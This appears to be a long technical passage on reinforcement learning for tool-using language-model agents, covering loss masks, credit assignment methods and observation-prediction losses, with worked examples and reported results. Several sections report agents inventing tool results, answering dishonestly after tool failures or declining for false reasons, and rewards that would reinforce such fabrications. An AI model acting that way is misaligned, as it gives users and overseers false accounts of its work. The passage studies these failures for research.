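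The answer changes if one model plays both parts. Let the main agent write turns aₖ in contexts hₖ, and let its sub-agent write turns bⱼ in contexts gⱼ. If the same policy π samples both, the log-probability of the whole attempt contains

Σ log π(aₖ | hₖ) + Σ log π(bⱼ | gⱼ)

Both sums depend on the parameters being trained, so both belong in the gradient. The sub-agent's summary should count in context gⱼ, where the sub-agent wrote it. The copy that the harness pastes into the main agent's transcript should have a mask of 0. Counting that copy would use log π(bⱼ | hₖ), the log-probability of the summary in a context where the policy never wrote it.

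A developer can train only the main agent's turns. If the sub-agent is a frozen copy of the model, this gives the correct gradient for the main agent. But if the two share weights, each update also changes the sub-agent, and the loss omits the effect of that change on the reward.

The same reasoning applies when an agent summarises its own history to save space. The summary is an action when the agent writes it and an input when the agent later reads it. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* describes a simpler workaround, which treats everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and trains only on what follows. After a long task, that may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

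The alternative is to keep each stretch as a separate training sample. In the coding runs of He, Zhang and colleagues, an attempt produced 2.4 samples on average, and only 36 percent of attempts remained a single sample. Every sample received the reward of the whole attempt, so averaging rewards over samples can distort the advantages. Suppose a successful attempt with reward 1 splits into three samples and a failed one with reward 0 remains whole. The mean reward is 0.5 over the two attempts but 0.75 over the four samples. Without dividing by the standard deviation, averaging over samples gives each sample from the success an advantage of +0.25 instead of +0.5, and the failure −0.75 instead of −0.5, only because the harness split one transcript. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over attempts.

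### Tool results the agent invents

An agent can also write the tool's reply itself. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one set of runs, 469 traces from proprietary models contained no executed tool call. All but seven of these had a single model output that contained both an action (a request to use a tool) and the final answer.

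The harness made this possible because it did not stop the model after the action, and its parser gave priority to a final answer. The attempt therefore ended before the tool could run, and the answer stated the result the model had predicted. Across all runs of this type, including those of open-weight models, between 0 and 42.5 percent of a model's traces reported made-up tool results. These figures are lower bounds, since the detection rule missed about a third of the cases a judging model found. The interface also had a large effect on tool use. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of traces with this harness and in 93.5 percent with its native function-calling format.

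When the policy invents a tool result, those tokens belong in the loss because the policy sampled them, even if they sit between markers normally reserved for tool output. Code that masks by marker would give them a mask value of 0, so an invented result that led to a wrong answer would not be penalized by the negative advantage.

The correct mask doesn't by itself discourage the agent from making up tool results. Suppose the agent remembers that Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2003, writes a fake search result with that year and answers correctly. A reward that checks only the answer gives the attempt a 1, and every token the agent sampled gets a positive advantage, including those in the fake result. To prevent this, the developer needs a harness that stops generation after each tool call, or a reward that checks whether the tool ran.

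A model can also invent information after a real tool call. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned something unusable. They tested eight types of failure in 16 fictional settings, such as banking and medical records. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest, which they defined as either giving a value that the tool's reply couldn't support or declining for a false reason.

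The dishonesty rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signaled the failure. The rate was 0 when the reply had an error status and 45.3 percent when the status was "ok" but the value was redacted. Some of these dishonest responses repeated the unusable value as if it were an answer, rather than inventing one. Adding an instruction to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate to 0.87 percent. A model of the same family labeled the responses, and its labels were checked against one person's on 30 items.

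Neither study trained a model, so neither shows how masking affects these habits. In Sethi and colleagues' setting, a mask would exclude the broken reply from the loss but keep the agent's unsupported claim. The grader would determine whether that claim received a positive or negative advantage. The policy also samples the declaration of "FAILED", so a reward could encourage it directly.

### When a guess returns as evidence

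An invented result can mislead the agent that wrote it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how, using an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

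When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, the same formula gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the formula would have given probability 1 to box 2.

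The mistake is to use the factor P(opens 1 | prize in 1), which describes someone who knows where the prize is. The model's choice was an *intervention*, an action fixed without that knowledge, written do(opens 1). The factor drops out and the probability stays where it was:

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = ½

Opening the box does provide evidence, because the model then observes a prize or a frog. Ortega and colleagues call treating one's own actions as evidence about the world *self-delusion*. They simulated a choice among five slot machines, where an imperfect expert favours the best one. When the imitator treated past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

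The same thing can happen with a search result. Suppose the agent considers 1993 and 2003 equally likely as the year of Utzon's prize, and a real search engine gives the correct one of the two years 95 percent of the time. If a real result gives 1993, the agent should assign that year a probability of 0.95. If the agent picks 1993 at random and writes a fake result around it, the probability should stay at 0.5. But if it later mistakes the fake result for a real one, it will raise the probability to 0.95 and be wrong in half of such cases.

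While the agent is working, the loss mask can't prevent it from mistaking a tool result it invented for a real one. The mask shows the training code which tokens the agent sampled, but the model never sees it. If the agent can write the same markers as the harness, real and invented results can look identical in its context. Reserving those markers for the harness would at least give the model a reliable sign of where the text came from.

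The strength of the effect in practice depends on what else the agent knows. Ortega and colleagues expect little self-delusion when other observations already reveal the missing information. For example, a later real search that returns 2003 could correct the fake one. Their argument is also about models that imitate experts, but reinforcement learning can teach an agent to treat its own text differently.

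Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that retraining a model on its own actions removes self-delusion, and demonstrate this with small models in simple games. This seems to conflict with a warning from Ortega and colleagues that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its errors. But in the games, the training data includes what the environment did after each of the model's actions, so the data shows the consequences of a wrong guess. Text written by the model alone has no such check. An attempt in which the model invents a search result is closer to this second case, because no search engine replied and the only outside feedback is the final reward.

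## Dividing the reward among the agent's own tokens

After the mask selects the tokens that count, the training code must divide the reward among them, a problem known as *credit assignment*. The simplest option is GRPO's, which gives all of these tokens the same advantage.

Suppose the agent makes two searches for the Utzon question. The first is for the opera house's opening hours and is useless. The second returns a passage with the year of the prize, and the agent answers 2003. If the advantage is +1, the useless query, the useful query and the answer all receive +1. If the agent had answered 1957 instead, the useful query would have received −1.

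GRPO cannot tell these turns apart because the scoring function returns only one number per attempt. Comparing attempts shows which ones did better, but not which turn made the difference.

The uniform advantage is still right on average. Suppose half of all attempts begin with a useful query and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half begin with a wasted query and succeed 40 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.6. Without division by the standard deviation, useful queries receive +0.2 on average and wasted ones −0.2. But the fifth of useful queries whose attempts fail receive −0.6, and the two fifths of wasted queries whose attempts succeed receive +0.4.

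These errors cancel only over many attempts. Longer attempts require a larger number of them, because the other decisions in each attempt add more randomness to its reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites a software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### When failed attempts contain more tool calls

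If the loss is a sum over tokens, a uniform advantage gives more weight to attempts with more text. Suppose three of four attempts at a question succeed, each using 10 tokens to write tool calls. The fourth fails after several retries and uses 40. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure. The total credit for calling tools is then

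3 · 10 · 0.25 − 40 · 0.75 = 7.5 − 30 = −22.5

On balance, the update discourages the sampled tool calls, although most attempts succeeded.

The success rate doesn't affect the sign of this total. Let K⁺ of G attempts succeed and K⁻ fail, with an average of z⁺ and z⁻ tool-call tokens. Each success has an advantage of K⁻/G and each failure −K⁺/G, so the total is

K⁺ · z⁺ · K⁻/G − K⁻ · z⁻ · K⁺/G = (K⁺K⁻/G) · (z⁺ − z⁻)

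It is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens on average than successful ones.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for a common version of multi-turn GRPO, which counts an attempt's reward once for each of its turns when computing the mean and standard deviation. For a group with both right and wrong answers, and before any update on the batch, the average credit per agent token from tool calls is

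C = (Mσ/N) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

Here M is the number of turns in the group, N the number of tokens the agent wrote, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards counted by turn. The last factor compares tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts, so tool calls receive negative total credit if and only if failed attempts contain more of these tokens per turn.

Suppose each success in the example has two turns (a call and an answer) and the failure has five (four calls and an answer). The successes then average 5 tool-call tokens per turn and the failure averages 8, so the total is still negative.

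The paper reports this imbalance in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. The agent called the tool again in 89.4 percent of cases when its first program failed, but in only 11.9 percent when the program ran. The average number of calls in failed attempts therefore rose from 1.13 in the first 200 training steps to 2.03 in the next 300, while the average in successful attempts stayed near 1.15. Total tool credit was negative in 80.8 percent of batches. Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 39.0 percent and then fell to 26.6 percent, below the 35 percent of a model trained without tools.

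Most of the negative totals came from the weighting by length. When the researchers recomputed the credit for the same batches with equal weight for every attempt, only 8.2 percent of the totals were negative. The researchers report no training run that changes only this weighting, so it is unclear whether equal weighting would have prevented the decline. Equal weighting also weakens the penalty on each token of a long failed attempt, because it divides the penalty by the attempt's length.

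Negative total credit also doesn't mean the agent will use its tools less. In this run, the share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly, from 67.8 to 72.1 percent, while the share of calls that executed successfully fell from 69.4 to 48.4 percent. Broken calls can also cause failed attempts, so the measurements don't show how much of the drop in successful execution the negative credit caused.

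The zero-sum result of Shen and colleagues may explain why the total is a poor predictor. Once the agent has opened a call, it must write some token next, so adding a constant to the advantage of every token inside the call has no effect on average. Adding the constant at the marker that opens the call does have an effect, because the agent could have answered there instead.

### Correcting the credit for tool calls

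The paper's remedy, *Transition-Aware Credit Assignment* (TACA), has three parts. The first, Advantage Projection, computes the mean advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the mean is negative, it raises each of these tokens' advantages by the same amount to bring the mean to zero. In the example, the mean is −22.5/70, or −0.32. Afterward, tool-call tokens receive +0.57 in the successes and −0.43 in the failure, and the two totals cancel. Each tool-call token in a success still receives 1 more than each one in the failure.

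By the argument above, inside a call this shift acts mostly like a different baseline, which can change the noise in the updates but has little effect on their average. At the opening marker, however, it acts as a bonus for using the tool.

Decision Contrast directly adjusts the choice to call a tool. It compares the mean reward of attempts that used a tool with the mean reward of those that answered without one. If three of five attempts with a tool succeeded and one of three without a tool did, the difference is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. TACA shrinks this difference when either group is small, then adds it to the advantage of the markers that open tool calls and subtracts it from the advantage of those that open direct answers. If direct answers did better, the difference would be negative and the correction would discourage tool calls.

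Supervised Replay stores the agent's tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model with an SFT loss to reproduce them in their original contexts.

TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested:

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6 | 15.2 |

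It also helped outside mathematics. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the smallest Qwen model's success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.2 percent.

Removing any one part from the smallest Qwen model's training lowered its score by about 3 points: 2.97 for Advantage Projection, 2.66 for Decision Contrast and 3.03 for Supervised Replay. Supervised Replay doesn't divide the reward, so a good part of TACA's gain may come from practising well-formed calls. The mathematics runs used one training seed, and no run tested Advantage Projection by itself. The results are stronger evidence for the combined method than for the claim that negative tool credit causes the decline.

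### Improbable tokens after tool output

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a different way multi-turn training can fail. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to solve math problems with Python, masking all tool output. Gradients still spiked and performance collapsed, whereas a version limited to a single turn trained smoothly.

They attribute this to program output, which often looks unlike the text the model was trained on. The model's predictions become less certain after such output, so it samples more low-probability tokens. Those tokens join the context and make the next turn even stranger. In one attempt they plotted, the model's tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Some had low probabilities in the second and third turns, and the fourth turn was nonsensical, with extremely low probabilities.

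The policy sampled these tokens, so the mask doesn't remove them. Their low probabilities produce large gradients, and the probability ratio can make the gradients even larger. If earlier updates on the batch raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, the ratio is 20, and the clip doesn't limit it when the advantage is negative.

SimpleTIR looks for *void turns*, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. If an attempt contains one, SimpleTIR drops the whole attempt from the policy loss. This removes the improbable tokens and also spares the good turns before them from a negative advantage. Xue and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. Because some runs were unstable, the table gives the best score each reached within 1,000 gradient steps:

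| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop attempts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The filter clearly helped in this setup, but the table only partly supports the explanation. If improbable tokens were the whole problem, masking them should have helped more than it did. Xue and colleagues attribute the weak result to thresholds that are hard to tune and to the remaining credit problem. Multi-turn attempts are also longer than single-turn ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of tool output.

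The benefit may also depend on the model. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compared methods on instruction-tuned models, where SimpleTIR averaged 27.5 percent with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 39.7 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model. Multi-turn GRPO without the filter scored slightly higher on both, at 28.6 and 39.9 percent. The filter also prevents attempts with a void turn from receiving a negative advantage, so training doesn't directly discourage void turns.

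Some collapses involve tokens that become too probable. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tasks with many different tools. The markers for opening a tool call and ending a turn became increasingly likely, until the model wrote little except those two markers in a row. Its performance held up better when the researchers changed the format of the task, which suggests it had not lost the underlying skill.

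SFT on tool-use examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in this model, though Qwen3-1.7B sometimes collapsed even after SFT. Alternating SFT with reinforcement learning made training more stable but lowered performance on unfamiliar formats and content. These results are consistent with the contribution of Supervised Replay in TACA, which also gives the model examples of correct calls regardless of the current batch's rewards.

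### Estimating what a turn was worth

TACA still gives every call in an attempt nearly the same credit, and SimpleTIR keeps or drops whole attempts. Rewarding a useful query more than a wasted one requires an estimate of what each turn contributed.

In principle, an experiment could measure this. Zhang describes restoring the exact state before a turn, trying both the agent's action and a reference action, and letting the same policy finish each attempt under the same conditions. If the agent's query leads to success in 8 of 10 continuations and the reference query in 4 of 10, the estimated credit is +0.4. This estimate is unbiased, but it requires many extra runs and a way to restore every file, database and browser session the agent may have changed, not just the text of the transcript. The methods below use estimates that are easier to compute.

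Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure how much each tool call helps a frozen copy of the starting model predict the correct answer. After each tool reply, the copy computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given the transcript so far. TRACE drops the minus sign and adds 0.1 to get a gap d, which shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. A turn's basic credit is

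log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Suppose the gap is 3.0 at the start of the Utzon question. A useless search leaves it at 3.0 and earns log 1 = 0. A useful search reduces it to 0.75 and earns log 4 = 1.39. A misleading search then raises it to 1.5 and earns log 0.5 = −0.69. The total is 0.69, or log(3.0/1.5), which depends only on the first and last gaps. The agent therefore can't increase the total by adding useless searches.

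A search sometimes returns only a list of links, and the answer appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages a turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight. With this averaging, the total credit no longer depends exactly on the endpoints alone. TRACE then multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. The loss excludes the tool's reply, but the reply helps determine the credit of the call that produced it.

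Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on multi-step search questions and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 when trained with TRACE and 30.0 with GRPO. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6 with TRACE and 36.4 with GRPO.

The method requires a known, short answer. It also measures how predictable the answer is, which can differ from how much evidence the agent has found. If the agent guesses 2003 and writes that year in its query, the frozen model may assign 2003 a higher probability even if the search returns nothing useful.

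*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares the same turn across several attempts. Each generated task comes with a reference list of correct tool calls for each turn. A turn earns 1 if the agent makes all the listed calls with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the second turn, their advantages for that turn are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An attempt that gets the second turn right but fails the third can therefore still receive a positive advantage for the second.

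The method adds a smaller advantage based on later turns, and counts success in those turns only if the current turn was correct. Qwen3-8B trained with this method scored 37.5 on BFCL-v3 and 32.4 on τ²-Bench, two tests of multi-turn tool use, compared with 35.3 and 30.1 when trained with GRPO.

The quality of these comparisons depends on the reference calls. Zhou and colleagues prove that if another attempt in the group matches the reference, a turn that departs from it gets a negative advantage, however well the rest of that turn's attempt goes. They present this as protection against rewarding lucky mistakes, but it would also penalise a valid route that the reference list doesn't contain.

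### Carrying a value across a masked observation

A value function like the one in PPO learns from the rewards of earlier attempts, so it needs neither a reference list nor a known answer. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single value function to make two kinds of estimate, one before each turn and one before each token the agent writes.

A value function has to deal with the tool's reply between two turns. Let V(i) be the estimated future reward just before the agent writes token i. VETTA computes the advantage from the end of the attempt backwards:

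δᵢ = rᵢ + γ · V(next) − V(i)

Aᵢ = δᵢ + γλ · A(next)

Here rᵢ is any reward received at that point, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ controls how strongly later changes in the estimates affect earlier tokens. "Next" means the next token the agent wrote, so the calculation skips everything the tool returned.

In the 360-token transcript, the agent's query ends at token 40, and its answer begins at token 341. Suppose the value function estimates a 0.4 chance of success just before token 40 and a 0.8 chance just before token 341, when its input includes the search results. With γ = 1 and no reward in between, δ for token 40 is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. The 300 search-result tokens receive no advantage, but they raise the second estimate, and the query gets credit for the increase. Part of that increase may be due to luck in what the search engine returned, but the effect of luck averages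 out over many attempts.

If the code instead treated each search-result token as a step, the query's credit would depend on λ. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 at the hundredth token of the results. With λ = 0.95, the query's advantage would include that increase multiplied by only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The query would get almost no credit for finding the passage, only because the passage came late in the results. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and skipping the results gives the same advantage as stepping through them.

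VETTA sets both parameters to 1 for its token estimates and to 0.95 for its turn estimates, which move directly from one turn to the next. It gives each response its turn advantage and uses the token estimates only to distribute credit within the response. For example, if the turn advantage is +0.4 and three tokens have separate advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, subtracting their mean leaves −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Adding the turn advantage then gives final advantages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which still average 0.4.

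This method did well in four simulated environments. On ScienceWorld, which contains text-based science tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 52.2 percent of cases when trained with VETTA and 38.1 percent with GRPO. Turn-PPO, which uses only turn estimates, reached 50.7 percent, so most of the gain came from distinguishing turns rather than tokens.

### When finer credit does worse

The uniform advantage is noisy, but it doesn't depend on a judgment about individual turns. Every method that divides the reward adds such a judgment, and a systematic error in it can push training in the wrong direction however many attempts the agent makes. The published experiments include several cases in which finer credit did worse than GRPO:

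| Test and model | GRPO | A finer method that did worse | The full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 28.9, TRACE with the longest look-ahead | 35.6, TRACE |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 30.1 | 27.3, ToolVerse with credit for the current turn only | 32.4, ToolVerse |
| Sokoban with intermediate rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9 | 29.2, token-level value estimates | 80.7, VETTA |

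In TRACE, looking too far ahead credits a turn with later progress that it may not have caused. As Tao and colleagues increased the weight on the turn credit, the score rose from 33.6 to 35.6 and then fell to 31.1. At high weights, training favours making the answer easier for the frozen model to predict, at the expense of answering correctly.

ToolVerse had the opposite problem when it ignored later turns, and the trained model scored 27.3, slightly below the untrained model's 27.9. An early call can meet its own target and still leave the agent badly placed for the next one. Some safety researchers propose deliberately withholding credit for later consequences, and this result suggests that doing so can reduce performance. Adding later credit without requiring the current turn to be correct raised the score only to 28.2.

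How a method combines its estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues kept VETTA's value function design fixed and changed only the advantage given to the policy. The success rate was 67.4 percent with token advantages alone and 59.8 percent with turn advantages alone. Adding the two lowered it to 55.0 percent, because both shifted the credit of the whole response. Subtracting the mean token advantage before adding raised it to 72.8 percent.

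Learned values can also fail in a way that more data of the same kind won't fix. In Zhang's example, a hidden state has two possible values, and in every recorded attempt the agent's action matches the state and the attempt succeeds. The records never include the result of the other action, so action 1 might work in both states while action 0 works in only one, or the reverse. Training a value function on these records can't establish which action is better, but restoring the state and trying the other action could.

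The reported gains of the full methods are larger than most of the differences between their variants, but few come from repeated training runs. Tao and colleagues used single runs for their ablations. Chen and colleagues report error bars on most of their tests, but these come from sampling one trained model several times, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

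## Training the agent to predict what its tools return

When every attempt at a task fails, GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from those attempts. But the transcripts still record how real tools responded to the agent's commands. To learn from these responses, several papers from 2026 add an *observation-prediction loss*, which trains the model to predict the tool's reply whether or not the attempt succeeded.

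### Prediction without a reward

In the earlier two-page example, a tool returned page A or page B with probability 0.5 each, and a reward-weighted loss kept raising p, the model's predicted probability of page A.

The usual observation-prediction loss is *cross-entropy*, which averages −log of the probability the model gave to the text that actually appeared. For this tool it is

L = −0.5 · log p − 0.5 · log(1 − p)

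The loss is 1.20 at p = 0.9, 0.92 at p = 0.8 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, where it is lowest. Training changes the log-odds of page A in proportion to 0.5 − p, so it lowers them at p = 0.9 and raises them at p = 0.1. At p = 0.5, the updates from the two pages cancel. If the tool returned page A 70 percent of the time, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.7.

Even a perfect model of this tool has a loss of 0.69, because the next page is random. Real tool output also contains text that no model can predict, such as random file names.

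In normal use the model never writes the tool's reply, so better predictions are useful only if they improve its choice of actions. There is some reason to expect that they will. To predict the output of a test, for example, a model has to keep track of which files it has changed and whether the changes fixed the bug, and the same parameters then choose its next command.

### Two losses from one pass

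*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on agents that work in a terminal. For each task, the policy makes 16 attempts of up to 16 turns. Unit tests at the end of each attempt give a reward of 1 or 0, and the GRPO loss on the action tokens is unchanged.

The usual single pass over each transcript already produces a log-probability for every token, including the terminal output that GRPO leaves out. ECHO averages the terminal output's log-probabilities into a second loss, with no advantages, and adds it at a small weight:

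L = L_GRPO(action tokens) + 0.05 · L_env(terminal output)

L_env = −(1/|O|) · Σ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

The sum runs over the terminal output, and |O| is the number of observation tokens in the attempt. ECHO needs no extra attempts or second model.

Suppose an attempt contains 60 action tokens and 300 tokens of terminal output, and each loss averages over its own tokens. An action token with an advantage of 1 has a coefficient of 1/60, while a terminal token has 0.05/300, a hundred times smaller. But if all 16 attempts fail, the GRPO loss contributes nothing and the whole update comes from the prediction loss. This matters for weak agents. In the Qwen3-8B runs, often fewer than 15 percent of attempts succeeded.

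ECHO doesn't train on the harness's own warnings about badly formatted commands. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps, after which they provided almost no gradient. Terminal output continued to provide a gradient because its file names, errors and test results differ from task to task.

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps each, with and without the prediction loss. One was a version of Qwen3-8B that had already gone through SFT on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that succeed, on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks:

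| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-8B after expert SFT | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |

Each model made five attempts per task, or 445 in all, so the near doubling for Qwen3-8B was a rise from 12 successes to 23. The standard error of these scores is about 1.5 percentage points, which makes this gain only moderate evidence of a real improvement. The larger model's rise from 23 successes to 48 is much harder to attribute to chance. ECHO added one success when training started from the expert-trained model.

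Demonstrations may already teach much of what the prediction loss teaches. On 100 held-out tasks similar to those used in training, ECHO starting from the plain Qwen3-8B scored 63.7 percent, about the same as the 63.5 percent for expert SFT followed by GRPO. But the overlap can't be complete, since adding ECHO to the expert-trained model raised its score on these tasks to 73.1 percent. The weight of the loss may also have affected the results. The main text gives it as 0.05 in every run, but an appendix lists 0.02 for runs that started from the expert-trained model.

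The models learned to predict terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this on transcripts from a stronger agent, Qwen3-32B. On tasks similar to the training tasks, ECHO lowered Qwen3-8B's cross-entropy per token from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the typical probability it gave each correct token rose from 0.75 to 0.93. On a less familiar set, TBLite, the cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone barely changed these figures, even though it made the agents better at their tasks.

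### Training with the reward switched off

Learning to predict what its tools return might help an agent act even without any reward. To test this, Shrivastava and colleagues trained their strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO model for up to 100 more steps without the GRPO loss. The agent still chose commands and read the results, but the updates no longer depended on whether it solved the task.

The agent's success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on tasks similar to those in its earlier training, by 10.0 points on a new set of Python scripting tasks, and by 5.2 points on a mixed set of data processing, software development and system operations tasks. It fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

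For the three less familiar sets, the researchers trained only on attempts in which every tool call was valid. On these tasks the agent more often wrote malformed calls and got stuck in loops, and the loss could teach it to predict the results of its own mistakes. They suspect TBLite still went badly because its output is less informative. A Python error often points to the line that needs changing, while TBLite tasks depend more on settings and processes that the terminal doesn't show.

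The reported changes come from each run's best checkpoint, so the gains look larger than they would at a typical checkpoint. The model had also already been trained with rewards for 500 steps. The results suggest that prediction can sometimes improve an agent that already works fairly well, but they are little evidence that it could train one from scratch.

### Why too much prediction can ruin an agent

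Shrivastava and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.2 for the prediction loss and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, runs could collapse, with the agent producing terminal output that was easy to predict but useless for the task.

The prediction loss doesn't directly reward the agent for choosing predictable commands, even though such commands lower the loss.

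Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between a command that always prints the same line and a test that passes half the time. A model with accurate predictions has a loss of 0 after the first command and 0.69 after the test, for an average of 0.35. The agent could lower this average by running the test less often. Whether training pushes it to do so depends on the gradient. If ℓ(a) is the prediction loss after command a, the gradient of the average is

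∇ Σ π(a) · ℓ(a) = Σ ℓ(a) · ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) · ∇ℓ(a)

The first sum on the right changes which commands the agent chooses, and the second improves its predictions after each command. ECHO computes only the second. Its loss takes the commands in the transcript as given, so the prediction loss never multiplies the log-probability of an action token. If a developer subtracted the prediction loss from the reward, training would also include the first sum, and the agent would have a direct incentive to avoid informative tests.

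The collapse therefore probably has an indirect cause, but this is an inference because the paper reports no experiment that isolates the cause. The model uses the same parameters to predict output and to choose commands, so large prediction updates may make its choices worse. If the agent then repeats a few trivial commands, its terminal output becomes predictable. The agent may be unable to recover, because GRPO provides no correction when all attempts fail, and the prediction loss provides little gradient once the output is predictable. The standard training recipe also had no KL penalty to pull the model toward its earlier behaviour.

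### Predicting tool text before reinforcement learning

Training on tool output can also happen earlier, during SFT. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang and colleagues call this method ActObs. SFT on agent transcripts normally uses a mask of 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for the tool's, and ActObs uses 1 for both. The reinforcement learning that follows is ordinary GRPO.

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal transcripts generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, in which tool output made up about 45 percent of the tokens. Then they ran 135 steps of GRPO. The table gives results on TerminalBench-2.0, where pass@16 is the percentage of tasks a model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

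| Model | Measure | SFT on actions only | ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, after SFT | pass@1 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 8B, after GRPO | pass@1 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B, after GRPO | pass@16 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| 4B, after SFT | pass@1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 4B, after GRPO | pass@1 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4B, after GRPO | pass@16 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

With ActObs, the larger model succeeded less often in a single attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21 without it. The smaller model improved on both measures, though by only one task at pass@16. ActObs also raised pass@1 after GRPO on a test of code editing in six programming languages, from 9.7 to 13.9 for the smaller model and from 12.7 to 14.2 for the larger one. The paper's error estimates come from resampling each trained model's attempts, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

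SFT on actions alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output, which may be part of the explanation. Within the first 10 to 20 training steps, the gradients for action tokens and observation tokens became almost perpendicular, so getting better at predicting one kind of token no longer helped with the other.

The larger ActObs model also kept more variety in its commands after GRPO, mostly in later parts such as options and file paths. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. One successful ActObs attempt tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence that appeared in none of the less varied attempts. Such variety helps an agent with 16 attempts but can hurt one with a single attempt. When Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the weight on tool text from 0 to 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 to 23.6 while pass@1 fell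 from 12.3 to 11.0. Sampling more randomly from the action-only model did not produce the same gain.

One experiment paired the agent's actions with observations from other transcripts to check whether the model has to see the right output after each command. After SFT on these shuffled pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 was 3.7, compared with 7.9 for normal ActObs. It also repeated the same command after 76 percent of errors, up from 52 percent.

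Wrong pairs are clearly harmful, but this control was tested only after SFT, when ActObs was still behind action-only training, so it doesn't show that correct pairs caused the later gains. At the same stage, a model trained with unrelated production logs in place of the real output scored 7.9, the same as ActObs. Running GRPO from both controls would be a better test.

Another of their controls is relevant to the collapse in ECHO. A model trained only on observations solved no tasks, even if it had first gone through SFT on actions. The transcripts were fixed, so the model could not seek out predictable output. Prediction training can evidently destroy an agent's ability to act even without an incentive to seek out such output, which fits the indirect explanation.

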